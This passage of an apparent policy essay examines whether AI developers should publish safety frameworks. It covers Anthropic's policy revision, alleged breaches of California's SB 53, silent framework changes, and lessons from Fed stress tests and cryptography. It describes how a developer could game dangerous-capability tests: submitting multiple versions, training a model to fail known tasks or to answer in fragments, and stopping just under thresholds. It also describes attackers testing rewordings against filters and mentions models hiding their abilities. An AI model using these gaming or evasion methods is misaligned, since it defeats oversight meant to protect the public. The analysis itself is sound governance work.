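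The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to its existing protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. Readers had understood that Anthropic would later be required to have security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, but the new policy lists this as a recommendation for the industry.

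One promise to delay remains. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise stops applying once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals, and the company will publicly grade its own progress toward them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally. Outside experts will review the reports in certain circumstances.

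Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

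The second reason was that governments had been slow to act and had come to put competitiveness first. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the stricter requirements alone. Anthropic cited RAND, which judged its own highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, also gave as a reason for it that a strict promise about how to act on a test result can bias the test. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own rules would require a damaging pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

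He also thinks the old policy achieved a good deal where its targets were realistic. It pushed many separate teams to make Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks for certain dangerous uses, and he believes the company wouldn't have reached the same standard without something like it.

Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, at first disliked the revision. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits to high risk while justifying a release would cause less alarm than a broken pledge or a pause. They expected rivals to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also objected that Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. They argued that if the problem is that no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing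 harder for regulation.

In response to the worry about rivals, Karnofsky argued that a company with little interest in safety would abandon its pledge anyway once it became burdensome, and that revising a pledge early, with an explanation, sets a better example than revising it at the last minute. He doubted that such a policy would make any frontier company unilaterally pause for long. OpenAI's partial stop in August 2026 lasted weeks, which is consistent with his view.

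Williams and Freund eventually came to a more positive view, preferring an honest change to a pledge that Anthropic would probably have escaped through its exception. That is a fair judgment of the choice Anthropic faced in 2026, but it reflects less well on the 2023 policy. Competition from less careful companies was foreseeable, and an advance promise was supposed to withstand it, so outsiders shouldn't have counted on the promise if it gives way under that pressure.

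The ambiguity of the thresholds is a better reason for the change, because Anthropic learned about it from experience. But the ambiguity could have justified clearer thresholds or a different test without justifying the end of the pledge. Ending the pledge depended on Anthropic's view that stopping while other developers continued would do more harm than good.

### Alleged breaches under California's law

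About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation that a developer had broken its own framework under the law. It accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI had classified the model as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the *Preparedness Framework* as requiring such a model to have extra safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

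OpenAI answered that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, OpenAI had written that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that indirect tests and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it.

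Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Even if OpenAI's interpretation was the intended one, OpenAI clarified the rule in the same report where it applied the rule to a finished model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before applying it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

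The second allegation, in September, concerned a rule that outsiders can check more easily. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to assessing each new model and assigning it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the safety documents for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers.

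OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had published assessments of these models under the *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project objected that those assessments don't cover loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, in which case the dispute is about whether it had to publish them. But in its reported reply, OpenAI didn't explain why the tiers are missing.

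Both allegations show that publication raises the chance of detecting a broken promise. The Midas Project could compare two sets of public documents without a leak or a subpoena. No one with the power to make a finding on either allegation has publicly done so.

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. Press reports mention no claim under SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, had already reported that the law didn't cover the attack, a gap that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers a mistake.

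The suit still matters for published promises because Bonta calls OpenAI's statements about safety deceptive. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those profits could far exceed SB 53's fines. OpenAI replied that it has been transparent about the incident and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

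### Changes that readers don't hear about

The 3.0 revision was at least public. Stelling and her colleagues praised Anthropic for explaining why it had removed the pledge, in contrast to other revisions they had seen. They also warned that, without a list of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted a commitment or weakened it.

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute tried to measure how often developers leave readers in that position. He collected every public version he could retrieve of the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit. The collection has 43 framework texts and each company's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced twelve revisions in detail,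 following 710 individual commitments.

He classified each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or newly added. He counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, for example, but rewording a sentence without changing its force was not.

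Zhu then counted a change as announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. A change was partly announced if the account identified the commitment or its general type but not what had happened to it. Microsoft's changelog, for instance, mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the company had moved from discussing improvements every six months to at least every twelve. A change was silent if the account didn't refer to it at all.

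Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account. Together they contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. Zhu calculated two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = silent / all material changes = 118 / 392 = 30%.

The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

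Several changes in the details matter. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the pace as an example of AI progress "substantially accelerating". It later deleted the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In its first framework, OpenAI committed to keep enabling external research and government access to its models. In the second version, it left outside evaluation to its own discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this change.

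Zhu's study also covers a change Anthropic made to its pause pledge sixteen months before removing it. In the second version, Anthropic replaced the pledge's original wording in one place with a promise to act promptly to reduce interim risk. Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account. Anthropic fully announced only 28 of the 86 material changes in version 3.0, though its account ran to about 14,000 words. It explained the end of the pledge at length but didn't mention that it would no longer keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

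Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That share falls to just under half of all material changes when the 173 new commitments are included. The companies were adding promises while loosening old ones, and these counts don't measure whether the new promises were worth as much.

The companies also told readers less about weakened commitments than about strengthened ones. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore at least hinted at both kinds of change about equally often, but were more likely to leave out the direction or substance when they weakened a commitment. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may be more interested in the new measures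 they have worked on.

### How far to trust the figures

The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also designed the coding rules and knew what he expected to find. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped with the first round of coding and did all the repeat coding. Two other Claude models coded a sample and agreed well with Zhu's final codes on which changes were material, but their agreement with him on whether a company had announced a change was below the level researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions.

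Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. The strict rate on the sample was 58% under Zhu's codes and changed little, to 52% and 55%, when others did the coding. The lenient rate was less stable, falling from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined disputed cases and reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The finding that companies leave much unexplained is therefore more reliable than the exact share of changes they fail to mention.

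The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. When he counted sections instead of individual commitments, 49% were silent on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient one. The 392 changes exclude five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. These are the best-documented revisions in the collection, so the figures don't describe how companies handle revisions in general. Zhu also had no comparable figures for other industries, so nobody can yet tell whether AI developers are unusually bad at this.

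### A duty to list each change

California already requires a developer to justify a material change. Zhu thinks this is the wrong requirement, or at least an incomplete one, because a company can explain a revision well without listing what it altered. Silent changes were no rarer after the law took effect. Their strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions that came with an account of what changed and 67% for the five later ones, but eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

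He proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. For Millbrook, one entry might read, "Trigger raised from 20 tasks to 24; weaker." This would take little work, since the people revising a document can record their edits as they go.

Zhu suggests that a redline would meet the duty, and it would certainly help. He traced Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's written summaries didn't mention two of them. But the redline didn't state the direction of those two changes, so it wouldn't fully satisfy his own proposal. A company could also bury one important edit in a redline among hundreds of trivial ones. A redline with a short list of the material changes would be better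 than either alone.

The duty would also need to cover old versions and unnumbered edits. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has a changelog for four versions, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its portal by the time Zhu collected the texts, so readers couldn't check the changelog against them. Meta changed its framework in March 2025 without changing the version number. It deleted the words "match or" from a statement about which models the framework covered, so models that only equalled the frontier were no longer covered.

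In the Millbrook example, a change that nobody notices costs the company almost nothing, so Millbrook would make it even when the rival was waiting and the gain was only $40 million. A list of changes would bring the cost closer to the $60 million of an open revision, and Millbrook would again keep its promise.

### The risk of teaching companies to promise less

The more a company suffers for breaking a promise, the riskier it is to make one. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known how people would treat later changes. OpenAI left its commitment to halt development out of the framework that California can enforce. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, its defence relied partly on ambiguous wording. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a vague framework is safest. Liability would add to the political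 reasons companies already have for being vague.

If SB 53 were already having this effect, weakening should have become more common after the law came into force. In Zhu's data, the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. This is weak evidence against the objection, because companies expected the law and could have started weakening their commitments earlier. The data also don't include promises that companies never made.

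A company gains little trust from a vague promise if readers notice that no one could catch the company breaking it. Customers and outside scorers could penalise vague commitments as well as broken ones, and a legislature could require a minimum level of detail. Without that pressure, enforcement would fall hardest on the companies that wrote the clearest rules. For example, OpenAI's missing risk tiers are easy to spot because OpenAI committed to having tiers.

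Some vague promises are also better withdrawn. A company that knows it won't pause alone helps readers by saying so. Williams and Freund suggested replacing such a promise with smaller ones that a company can keep, such as minimum safety staffing, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. These would commit Anthropic to less than the old pledge appeared to, but they might constrain it more in practice.

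A precise rule written early can turn out to be wrong. The Carnegie report on SB 53 raised this danger for legislation, and Karnofsky describes it happening inside a company. Anthropic's third safety level focused attention on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic may have neglected many duller improvements that would have made it more secure overall. He adds that staff who consider a requirement unreasonable may follow its wording while ignoring its purpose.

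This is a good argument for making rules easy to correct, and companies can correct them quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July 2026. The suspicion that follows a revision is more likely to deter an honest company from making one. Karnofsky would like people to judge each change on its merits, which they can do only if they know what changed.

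The timing of a change can also distinguish a correction from an attempt to avoid the original commitment. Millbrook could apply any new trigger only to models it hasn't yet tested. Raising the limit from 20 tasks to 24 would then still fix an oversensitive test, but it wouldn't allow Millbrook to sell Tern.

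## Gaming, misuse and outside scrutiny of a published procedure

Customers and watchdogs will read Millbrook's framework, but so will the engineers who want Tern released and anyone who hopes to steal Tern or use it to make a weapon. They can learn from a precise rule where the limits are, while other readers can notice if the rule is wrong. The balance between these risks and benefits depends on what Millbrook publishes, because the rule, the test tasks and the scoring method are useful to different people.

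### Passing a test without reducing the risk

Suppose an outside body tests Tern, and Millbrook wants it to pass. If Millbrook knows only the rule, that a model needs more safeguards once it solves 20 of 40 tasks, it can try to keep Tern's score just below 20. Tern solved 22 tasks, so say its true chance of solving each one is 55%. It would then score 19 or less by luck about 21% of the time. If Millbrook could submit five slightly different versions, all equally dangerous, and their scores varied independently, at least one would score below 20 about 70% of the time, and Millbrook would release that version. The testers can prevent this by applying the rule to the highest score any version gets.

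A company can also exploit rules about timing and size by stopping just short of a threshold, which would not make its model noticeably safer. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a developer under that rule could avoid them by stopping at a 3.9-fold increase. California's main duties begin at 10^26 computing operations, so a company could end its training run slightly below that.

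Knowing the forty tasks allows much worse gaming, because Millbrook could train Tern to fail just those tasks. That would lower Tern's score to 5 but hardly change the danger. Even a team that doesn't mean to cheat will gradually fit Tern to the test if it tries dozens of safety measures and keeps whichever ones lower the score.

A company that knows the scoring method could game the test without having seen the tasks. If graders give credit only for a complete set of instructions in a single answer, Millbrook could train Tern to answer in fragments. Tern would then fail the tasks, even though a patient user could still put the fragments together.

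Models may also learn about tests from public text. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a related worry, that research on AI misbehaviour will end up in training data, as one reason to keep some of that research private.

Publication does little to make gaming easier when a company tests its own models. Millbrook's engineers can ask the colleagues who wrote the forty tasks. To protect the test from its engineers, Millbrook has to keep the tasks from them, whatever it tells the public. Publishing the rule mainly informs outsiders, who are then more likely to notice that Millbrook tested five versions and released one. Gaming is a much stronger objection to publishing a test that somebody else runs, such as the American government's classified benchmark.

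### Why the Federal Reserve kept its models secret

Large American banks have taken a test of that kind since 2009. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, estimates how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The 2026 test covered 32 banks and assumed that unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell by about 30% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed's models are the equations that estimate a bank's losses from the recession scenario and the bank's holdings. Since 2020, the results have helped determine how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses, so a bank that looks safer in the test can pay more to its shareholders.

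The Fed published the recession scenario and results of its bank stress tests but kept much of the models secret. Until 2018 it described them only broadly. In 2019 it began to release some equations and key variables and to show how the models treated made-up loan portfolios, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary by two economists of their own research. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended the secrecy in 2016: "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system". Banks would take on more of whatever risks the models measured badly.

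Some banks gamed the test anyway. Michael Barr, a Fed governor and previously its vice chair for supervision, describes the "macro hedges" of the late 2010s in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). The banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession much like the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They offered little protection because the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices in a real downturn. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

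Barr tells this story as a warning against disclosure, and it does show that banks will exploit what they know. But they did so when the Fed disclosed far less than it does now, so secrecy about the models didn't prevent gaming.

### When a secret test does harm

Banks complained that they could prepare as well as possible for a secret test and still fail it unexpectedly, at great cost. Regulators might not be concerned about the harm to banks, but Leitner and Williams (2017) asked in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* whether this uncertainty also harms everyone else.

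They imagine one bank and one regulator. The bank chooses between a safe portfolio, which always passes the regulator's test, and a risky one, which may not. The bank knows exactly how the risky portfolio would hold up in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate from its model. The bank gains from any risky portfolio that passes, but society gains only if the portfolio is sound enough. If the bank fails the test, it must switch to the safe portfolio and bear a cost.

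Before any of this, the regulator commits to showing the bank its reading or keeping it secret. A bank that can see the reading takes the risky portfolio whenever it will pass, even if it knows the portfolio is bad for society. A bank that can't see it takes the risky portfolio only when

chance of passing × gain from passing ≥ chance of failing × cost of failing.

Secrecy deters gaming because bad portfolios fail more often, so a bank is wary of those it knows to be bad. But a nervous bank will also turn down good portfolios.

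Some invented numbers show both effects. Half of the risky portfolios are good and add $10 million to society's welfare, while the other half are bad and take away $10 million. The bank earns $10 million from either. The regulator's model passes 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. If the regulator reveals its reading, the average value to society is

0.5 × 0.8 × $10 million − 0.5 × 0.4 × $10 million = $2 million.

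The bank never fails in that case, so the cost of failing makes no difference. Under a secret test it matters a great deal.

| Bank's cost of failing | Risky portfolios it takes under a secret test | Value to society if secret | Value to society if revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Good and bad | $2 million | $2 million |
| $20 million | Good only | $4 million | $2 million |
| $50 million | None | $0 | $2 million |

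The regulator could reassure the most nervous bank with an easier test that passed 95% of good portfolios and 80% of bad ones. That bank would then take only good portfolios, for an average value of $4.75 million, and secrecy would again be better than publication. But the bank with a $5 million cost of failing would still take both good and bad portfolios, and its value to society would drop from $2 million to $0.75 million.

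Leitner and Williams prove that if failures cost society nothing, a regulator that can set the pass mark and knows what failure costs the bank never does better by revealing its reading. Revealing it can be better when the regulator is uncertain enough about the bank's costs, because no single pass mark suits both reckless and timid banks.

If each failure also costs society $1 million, the secret test of the $5 million bank is worth only $1.6 million, because the bank fails 40% of the time. Revealing the test is then better for the least and most cautious banks, and secrecy is better for the one in the middle.

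The argument also applies to AI, with a developer in place of the bank and a new model in place of the risky portfolio. A company that fears a secret government test might remove useful biology knowledge from its model or shelve a harmless one. However, secrecy discourages bad choices only because the bank knows which portfolios are bad. Millbrook may not know whether Tern can help someone build a weapon, in which case a secret test would worry the company without leading it to choose safer models.

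The possibility of catastrophe, however, strengthens the case for keeping the tasks and scoring secret. If a bad portfolio cost society $100 million, revealing the reading at the original pass mark would be worth minus $16 million, while the secret test would still be worth $4 million for the bank with a $20 million cost. A regulator could respond with a stricter pass mark. Leitner and Williams assume throughout that the regulator announces its pass mark in advance, so their argument for secrecy gives little support to hiding the pass mark.

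### The Fed changes its mind

Bank trade groups sued the Fed in December 2024, objecting to the opacity of the tests and seeking a chance to comment on the models and scenarios before the Fed used them. That month, partly in anticipation of the suit, the Fed said it would open the models to comment. On 24 October 2025 it proposed to do so and released the models' details. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, complained of "the absence of any meaningful appeals process", as ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. Five Democratic senators later made much the same complaint about the government's review of AI models.

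Barr cast the only vote against the Fed's proposal. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. He added that banks might crowd into the same assets and neglect their own risk management, since only the Fed's model would count. The Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

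He also expected banks to use their comments to object to whatever raised their capital requirements, while keeping quiet about risks the models missed. Each round of comments could make the test a little weaker. He warned that a test that is slow to change will fall behind. In his September speech, he had pointed to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose official stress test became formulaic before the 2008 crisis and failed to capture their growing risks.

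He calculated that three of the changed models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. That increase comes from rewriting the models, which the Fed proposed at the same time as publishing them, so it isn't an estimate of the effect of disclosure. The Fed said that changes to a fourth model would largely offset the increase.

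In February 2026 the Fed put off new capital requirements based on the tests until 2027 so it could first correct its models in response to comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, saw the delay as already the stagnation he had warned about. Bowman saw it as a chance to fix deficiencies. Both descriptions seem fair, because banks spent a year under outdated requirements and the Fed got time to find mistakes.

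The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any major change to the models. Starting in 2028, it will average each bank's results over two years, which it expects to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half (Bao Yilong, 2026, *Fed passes stress test reforms by six votes to one*, Wallstreetcn). On 3 December the trade groups told the court they were dropping their suit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

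It is too early to tell whether Barr was right about gaming. Banks have had the details of the models for only about a year, and the Fed has not yet set requirements with models that went through public comment.

He proposed instead that the Fed set capital requirements by ordinary regulation and keep the test as a secret, flexible way of finding weaknesses. Banks would then have less reason to game it. An AI developer could similarly let a bad score trigger a deeper investigation instead of deciding the release. That would reduce the incentive to game the forty tasks, but it would return the decision to the people under commercial pressure.

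### What an attacker learns

Cryptographers have argued about secrecy for much longer than bank regulators have. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, wrote in *La cryptographie militaire* that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of its design. Only the key, a short secret that users can change in minutes, has to stay hidden. Many people need to know the design, some of them will talk or lose their equipment, and replacing the design can take years.

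Kerckhoffs's principle fits Millbrook's plan for guarding Tern's weights quite well. Suppose the plan requires two people to approve any copy and an alarm to sound when large amounts of data leave the building. If a thief could steal Tern just by knowing this, the plan would be inadequate, and Millbrook should assume that a determined state will learn it from a former employee anyway. Millbrook can publish the design and keep the passwords, the approvers' names and the exact alarm level secret.

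The principle fits less well with the filters that stop Tern from answering dangerous requests. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key stays secure when its full design is known, because an attacker would still have to guess among about 3 × 10^38 possible keys. Millbrook's filter has no such key, so an attacker with a copy can try rewordings on their own computer until one gets through, perhaps after a few thousand attempts. The filter's details are therefore worth hiding, but Millbrook can still say which harms it covers and how long experts spent trying to beat it.

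Hiding the filter mostly just delays attackers, because they can experiment on Tern itself once it is on sale, although Millbrook then has a chance to notice them and close their accounts. When someone finds a reliable way round a capable model's safeguards, publishing the method before the developer has a fix mainly helps people who want to use it. *On closed-door AI safety research* otherwise favours openness but makes an exception for such details.

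Thresholds are different because they don't keep anyone out. A would-be poisoner who learns that Millbrook's trigger is 20 tasks out of 40 is no closer to getting help from Tern. The tasks are more like a key. They lose much of their value once the wrong people have them, and Millbrook can replace them. But biologists have to write the replacements, which takes far longer than generating a new key, and some tasks may themselves contain dangerous information.

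Facts about the present would help a thief most. Tern's score of 22 suggests that it is worth stealing, and the news that its security work is two months late suggests when to try. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require Millbrook to disclose a current weakness in its security. Millbrook could publish the rule immediately and wait until the work is finished to publish the state of its security.

### What other readers can find

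Publishing a cryptographic design also lets friendly experts attack it before adversaries do. The American government chose its current encryption standard through a public competition in which cryptographers tried to break each other's entries.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed about SB 1047, the California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. But in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they agreed that AI companies should publish their safety cases so that scientists and the public can evaluate the reasoning and suggest improvements. A safety case is a developer's explanation of why its model will behave as intended, or at least won't cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact sensitive passages, and no regulator would have to approve the document. Kokotajlo and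 Ball also want developers to publish the documents that describe how a model should behave. They compare this to open-sourcing code, which they say tends to make it more secure because people notice problems sooner.

Kokotajlo makes a more urgent version of the argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expects a company that builds one to keep it secret for months because it fears rivals and a public backlash. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, and they would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak the secret. He thinks the most likely result is a dangerous system that its makers wrongly believe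 to be safe.

He used to think that openness would make things worse by speeding up competition. He now believes that companies and countries are already racing about as hard as they can, and that foreign spies will find out most of what matters. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He also argues that a safety case would give a rival little help in building a more powerful model. This point is persuasive for arguments about whether a model is safe, but less so for the test results behind them, which may show a rival what is possible.

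Kokotajlo estimates that publication could bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the analysis of safety cases. He doesn't explain how he got those figures, and extra readers help only if they can see the problem. Suppose ten insiders each have a 5% chance of spotting a particular flaw, which gives them a 40% chance of finding it between them. Adding a hundred outsiders with a 1% chance each raises that to 78%. If the outsiders lack the evidence and have only a 0.1% chance each, it rises to 46%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each reader's chance is independent of the others'. The insiders may share a blind spot, and then a few outsiders could help more than the calculation suggests.

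Outsiders have already found faults in published AI procedures, including the ambiguous rule and missing risk tiers that the Midas Project pointed out at OpenAI and the silent changes that Zhu counted. These faults all concerned the wording of documents or whether a company had followed them. None of the critics showed that a test had missed a dangerous ability. To do so, they would have needed the test's tasks, the model's answers or access to the model. Outsiders have had influence on a more technical procedure, the Fed's bank stress tests. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports that two provisions of the final framework came from public comments. But the commenters included banks with large risk departments and detailed knowledge of their own loans, and few outside critics of AI companies have comparable resources.

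### Judging without the evidence

A developer could reasonably object that outsiders who see only the framework will often be wrong. They might call Millbrook's trigger too high without knowing that the forty tasks are unusually easy. Answering every mistaken complaint takes time from the people who run the tests. Barr similarly worried about whether the Fed had enough staff to handle yearly rounds of comments.

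The objection is strong against outsiders who claim to know whether Tern is safe, but much weaker against those who find a contradiction, a missing step or an unclear word, because they need only the text as evidence. Millbrook might also lose little by explaining that its tasks are easy, and a reader who had complained might then ask how Millbrook knows they are easy.

For harder questions, Kokotajlo proposes giving at least ten thousand external researchers heavily monitored access to every model that a company still uses internally. They could then test a safety case directly. But this would also give many people access to systems that may be unusually dangerous, so a much smaller group seems wiser for a model like Tern.

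Companies may be reluctant to publish the evidence that critics most need. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former policy researcher at OpenAI as saying that it was "much harder" to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. This is one person's account, and the same post lists more ordinary reasons for unpublished work, such as lack of time. But if it is typical, outsiders will see a company's procedure long before they see the flaws its staff have found in it.

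Lopsided comments like Barr's could be a problem for AI too. Developers know the most about the tests, and they have more reason to complain that a test is too strict than too easy. Millbrook could correct for this by paying any biologist who shows, in confidence, that Tern can do something dangerous that the forty tasks missed.

Employees have the best evidence of any critics, and Kokotajlo and Ball want legal protection for those who report serious risks or violations of the law. A published rule makes such a report easier to write. A tester who knew that Millbrook had tried five versions of Tern and counted only the lowest score could cite the rule in the framework that the company had broken, without revealing any of the test tasks.

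## Political sensitivity and the case for keeping procedures informal

A tester can cite a published rule against Millbrook, and a senator can read it aloud at a hearing. Reading out the trigger of 20 tasks out of 40 would probably do Millbrook little harm, but the senator might then ask why it is 20. The truthful answer is that Millbrook accepts the added risk from a model below the trigger because of what the model can do and what it will earn. A risk threshold states the accepted risk as a number, and few politicians or chief executives want to be publicly responsible for that number.

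### How a limit sounds

Suppose Millbrook publishes a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance that its models cause an accident that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 a year,

or one death every ten years on average. Road accidents in Britain kill about 1,600 people a year. But no actual year will have 0.1 deaths in it. In nearly every year nobody dies, and in a very rare one a thousand people do. "Millbrook accepts 0.1 deaths a year" and "Millbrook accepts a disaster that kills 1,000" both describe the rule accurately, and newspapers will prefer the second.

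The second description also has some merit. If ten developers each run a separate risk at that limit, the chance of a disaster is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 3% over thirty years. The people who might die didn't agree to the limit, and Millbrook's shareholders get much of the benefit. After a disaster, the document would show that the company had considered this outcome and gone ahead.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung cite a survey of the limits safety regulators have set on the risk of accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, British authorities treated a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The higher figure was a ceiling, and a risk just below it was still not considered satisfactory. A hostile reader can easily quote the ceiling without mentioning this.

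### Taboo and tragic trade-offs

Psychologists have tested how people react when someone weighs lives against money. Philip Tetlock calls such a comparison a taboo trade-off, because it sets something people hold sacred against something ordinary. A tragic trade-off sets one sacred thing against another, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, gave 228 people a story about a hospital manager who decides whether a five-year-old boy gets a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, another sick boy needs the only available liver. They also varied what the manager chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. They combined people's ratings into an outrage score from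 1 to 7.

| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decides quickly | Outrage if he thinks for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo version: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo version: keeps the money | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic version: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Tragic version: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Outrage more than doubled when Robert saved Johnny after long thought rather than immediately, apparently because he had seriously considered the money. In the tragic version, people thought more highly of him when he deliberated longer.

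This is awkward for anyone writing a safety framework, because the framework shows the public how carefully a company has thought. If readers believe Millbrook is weighing lives against revenue, they may think worse of it for having deliberated carefully. The same analysis may reassure them if they see lives on both sides, because Tern could help hospitals repair their software as well as help criminals attack it. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Developers therefore have a reason to leave revenue out of the published account, even when revenue is what the chief executive cares about.

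People across most of the political spectrum share the taboo. In an earlier experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from campus political groups about buying and selling things such as votes, organs and adoption rights. Outrage averaged 4.48 for these trades and 2.68 for routine purchases such as food or a house. Conservatives, liberals and socialists all objected, but libertarians barely minded. Publishing a price on lives could therefore anger legislators in both American parties.

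People in these experiments reacted to short stories in which Johnny has a name and an age, whereas the victims of a future AI accident are only a probability when a developer sets its limit. Viscusi (2000), in *Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life*, notes that society cares much more about identified people than about statistical ones. Publishing a limit might therefore cause little anger at first, and most of the anger might come after an accident, when the victims have names.

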